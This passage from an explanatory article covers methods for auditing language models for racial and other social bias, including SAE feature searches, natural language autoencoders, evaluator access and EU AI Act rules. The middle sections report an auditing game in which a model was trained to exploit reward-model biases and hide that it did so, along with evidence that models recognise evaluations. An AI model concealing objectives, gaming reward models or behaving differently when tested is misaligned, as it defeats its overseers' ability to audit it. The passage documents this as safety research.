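The null result also applies only to the prompt the auditor used. The mortgage researchers had a second model search for instructions that would produce a racial gap, and the most effective one led to approval rates of 37.6 per cent for white names and 10.0 per cent for Black names. But that instruction told the model to consider the applicant's name, so the gap partly shows that the model will use names when told to. Two other instructions that didn't mention names produced smaller gaps, of 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points.

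In step 4, the auditor should measure the gap between the groups, not how much the answers change overall. One good way is to copy a feature's strength from one version of an application to the other. Suppose the approval score is 0.5 higher for the white version than for the Black version. If the auditor gives the feature in the white version the strength it has in the Black version, and the gap falls to 0.4, the feature accounts for about a fifth of the gap in that pair. Unlike steering at many times the normal strength, this method uses only strengths that the model produces itself.

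If step 2 found no gap, step 4 has nothing to explain. Steering might still change decisions, but that would show only that someone could make the model discriminate. If there is a gap and changing the features doesn't reduce it, a broader intervention such as affine concept editing, which acts at every layer, is a fairer test of whether information about race matters. Even if no internal test explains the gap, the auditor has still found that the model treats the two versions differently.

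Random directions are a fairly weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model uses, so it may have little effect even at the right length. Directions from pairs of names within one group are a stronger control, because they include everything involved in swapping names except the change of group. The same pairs are useful in step 2. If swapping one white name for another also changes about 22 of 1,500 decisions, the original 22 changes probably have little to do with race.

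### How to avoid finding features by chance

An auditor is most likely to get false positives at step 3. The mortgage study searched dictionaries of about 16,000 features at each of four layers, which makes 65,536 comparisons if each dictionary has exactly 16,384 features. Even if none of the features were related to race, about 3,277 would pass a test at the 5 per cent level. The real number would be lower, since a feature that is inactive on every application can't differ between groups. If one label in a hundred mentioned ethnicity, crime or poverty, about 33 of the 3,277 false positives would look like real findings.

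The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00000076, or about 7.6 in ten million

With this threshold, the chance of even one false positive is at most 5 per cent. However, the test will miss many weak but real differences, because a difference has to be about 4.9 standard errors from zero to pass, instead of the usual 2 or so. The standard error measures how much an average varies by chance from sample to sample.

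A held-out set is often a better solution. The auditor searches all 65,536 features using half of the pairs, picks the 20 most promising, and tests only those on the other half. The threshold is then 0.05/20 = 0.0025, or about 3 standard errors. Halving the data makes each standard error about 1.4 times as large, so this is equivalent to about 4.3 standard errors in the full sample. That is a modest improvement on the 4.9 needed when testing all 65,536 features on the full sample, and the test will miss a real feature that isn't among the 20.

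The bigger advantage is that the auditor can read labels, try different tokens and drop features that look like noise in the first half without affecting the validity of the second test. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of how large a difference is, because features often make the shortlist partly by luck.

Neither method helps if the two halves contain the same names. The 1,500 pairs in the mortgage study use only 15 Black names and 15 white ones. A feature with a strength of 1 on one of the Black names and 0 on everything else would be active in about 100 pairs, so the average difference between the groups would be 0.067. This small difference is more than 10 standard errors from zero and would easily pass the Bonferroni threshold, even though the feature responds to one name and not to race.

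The auditor should therefore hold out names as well as applications. The mortgage researchers did this when they searched for biased instructions, reserving 40 per cent of the names and 40 per cent of the financial profiles for the final test. The auditor can also average each feature's activity by name, which gives 30 averages per feature, and check whether the difference between Black and white names is larger than the differences produced by dividing the same 30 names at random. For the feature above, every division gives a difference of the same size, so the real division is no different from a random one.

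The auditor should also check a null result in step 3 by adding an explicit statement of race to some applications and running the same search again. If the search still finds nothing, it was too weak for the auditor to conclude much about the original applications. If it now finds a race feature, the dictionary can represent race when the text states it, but may still miss the weaker signal from a name.

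### How much did SAEs help in an auditing game?

In these examples, the auditor knows which attribute to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues set a harder test in a 2025 auditing game, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective that its developers had trained into it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents audit a version of this model to compare tools over repeated runs.

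The model was a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. It had trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 mistaken preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These included a preference for recipes containing chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an agent had to go beyond listing odd habits and discover that the model had learned about documented errors in reward models and was exploiting them.

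SAEs did not reliably raise the agents' success rate, whatever other tools the agents had. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected those habits. In an earlier study, agents with an SAE succeeded only when the SAE's training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching those documents.

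This is one model with an artificial objective, and social bias is probably less unusual than a belief about an Oxford study. But the result suggests a similar risk for bias audits. An SAE might have features for particular surnames, neighbourhoods and colleges but not one for what they have in common.

Searching the training text was sometimes the best method. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched data from later stages.

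### Turning activations into text

The tool that did help was a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It describes an activation in a short piece of text instead of a list of features, and it has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the error

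‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

Without initial training, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the team first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that produced each activation. After this training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the originals, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

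The error term includes no reward for true or readable explanations, so the two parts could have developed a private code. The team found little sign of this. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

In the auditing game, agents with an NLA could find the hidden objective without access to training data. The NLA's explanations described the model's habits as known reward-model biases, and sometimes named the Oxford study. However, explanations from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not what they had in common. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. The researchers had changed the earlier study's grading rules to give more credit for evidence from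 inside the model, which seems reasonable for this question but makes the results harder to compare with older ones.

### Inferred gender and a mistaken nationality

NLA explanations can also mention traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the text only implies. This helps in a bias audit because the auditor doesn't need a dictionary entry for each trait, or even a list of traits to look for. Such a mention shows at most that the model has inferred the trait, so the auditor would still have to test whether the inference affects a decision.

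The verbaliser is also a language model and may have gender stereotypes. If an activation represents only that the user is a nurse, the verbaliser could still write that the user is a woman. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could in principle infer more than the activation contains. A good way to check whether the activation contains any information about gender is to test whether a probe can tell male nurses from female ones.

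Anthropic used NLAs when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and one case is close to social bias. Early versions of the model sometimes replied to English prompts in languages such as Russian or Arabic. In one Russian case, well before the reply began, the explanations repeatedly described the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the explanations mentioned Russian before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

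The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples, which are much stronger evidence than the explanations alone because they don't depend on the NLA.

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently from usual, so equal outputs in an audit may not mean equal treatment in ordinary use. The researchers checked for this recognition in Opus 4.6 by sampling 50 tokens from each transcript and looking for explanations that referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts contained such a reference, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned an evaluation in its answers. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4 per cent. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all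 11 evaluations where the team tried it. Invented loan applications may look artificial too, so an auditor should make them as realistic as possible.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On a blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's text did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

### Errors and costs

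The most important known error is confabulation. For example, an NLA described a passage about Korean historical records as citing a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often correct than names or quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Further training didn't noticeably reduce the rate of false claims.

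They also deleted individual claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to check any particular claim. All these tests cover statements about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Statements about what the model has inferred are much harder to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the method as turning Claude's "thoughts" into text, which makes the explanations sound more reliable than they are.

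An auditor can test a claim in an explanation of a model's activations by editing the claim and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers tried this on a toy task in which the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in an explanation, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. An auditor could change "woman" to "man" in the same way. But steering worked only about half the time in another experiment, which changed the planned rhyme of a poem, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's original behaviour in the number task through Anthropic's public interface.

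NLAs also require a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The NLA then writes about 500 tokens to explain each activation, so reading every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reading one token in each of 3,000 loan applications would take about 1.5 million tokens of explanation, which is manageable, but the auditor would have to choose the right token in each.

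### Who can look inside?

Anyone who can send inputs to a model can carry out the first two steps of the audit. The remaining steps require access to its activations, and step 4 also requires changing them while the model runs. For models with public weights, outsiders mainly need hardware and skill to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained NLAs for several of these models. For closed models, outsiders need the developer's cooperation.

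OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the staff responsible, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

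Goodfire will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training, which is the task closest to the methods discussed here. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. None of these tasks is an audit of social bias.

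The terms also limit what the assessors can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

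OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but many safety researchers think the company's new programme falls far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for such access two months earlier, partly because outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In a bias audit, access to training data and earlier checkpoints could help explain where an association came from, as it did when Anthropic traced the unexpected replies in Russian.

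### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets special rules for high-risk uses. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include employment, education and credit assessment, so they cover most of the decisions a bias audit would examine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by EU product legislation.

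A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring model without meeting these requirements, although other discrimination law still applies.

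Once the rules take effect, providers of high-risk systems must have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The regulation's explanation of this duty doesn't mention activations or features. A provider that tests only outputs might therefore comply, though detailed standards could require more.

The amendment also clarifies when providers may use sensitive personal data to look for bias. The new rule, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, covers data such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Providers may use such data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Companies that use high-risk systems,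 and those that provide or use other AI systems, may rely on the same rule, but it doesn't require them to test for bias.

These conditions favour audits that use invented applicants, because an outside auditor can see the applicants' details without receiving anyone's private data. The sparse probe for hospital notes needs each patient's recorded race, so a method like it would have to meet the stricter conditions.

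The EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access to the AI systems it directly supervises and to explain them, and it can appoint outside auditors to help. National bodies that enforce equality law have less direct powers. They can obtain documents kept under the EU's AI Act by asking the authority that supervises the market. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether fundamental rights law has been breached, they can also ask that authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system.
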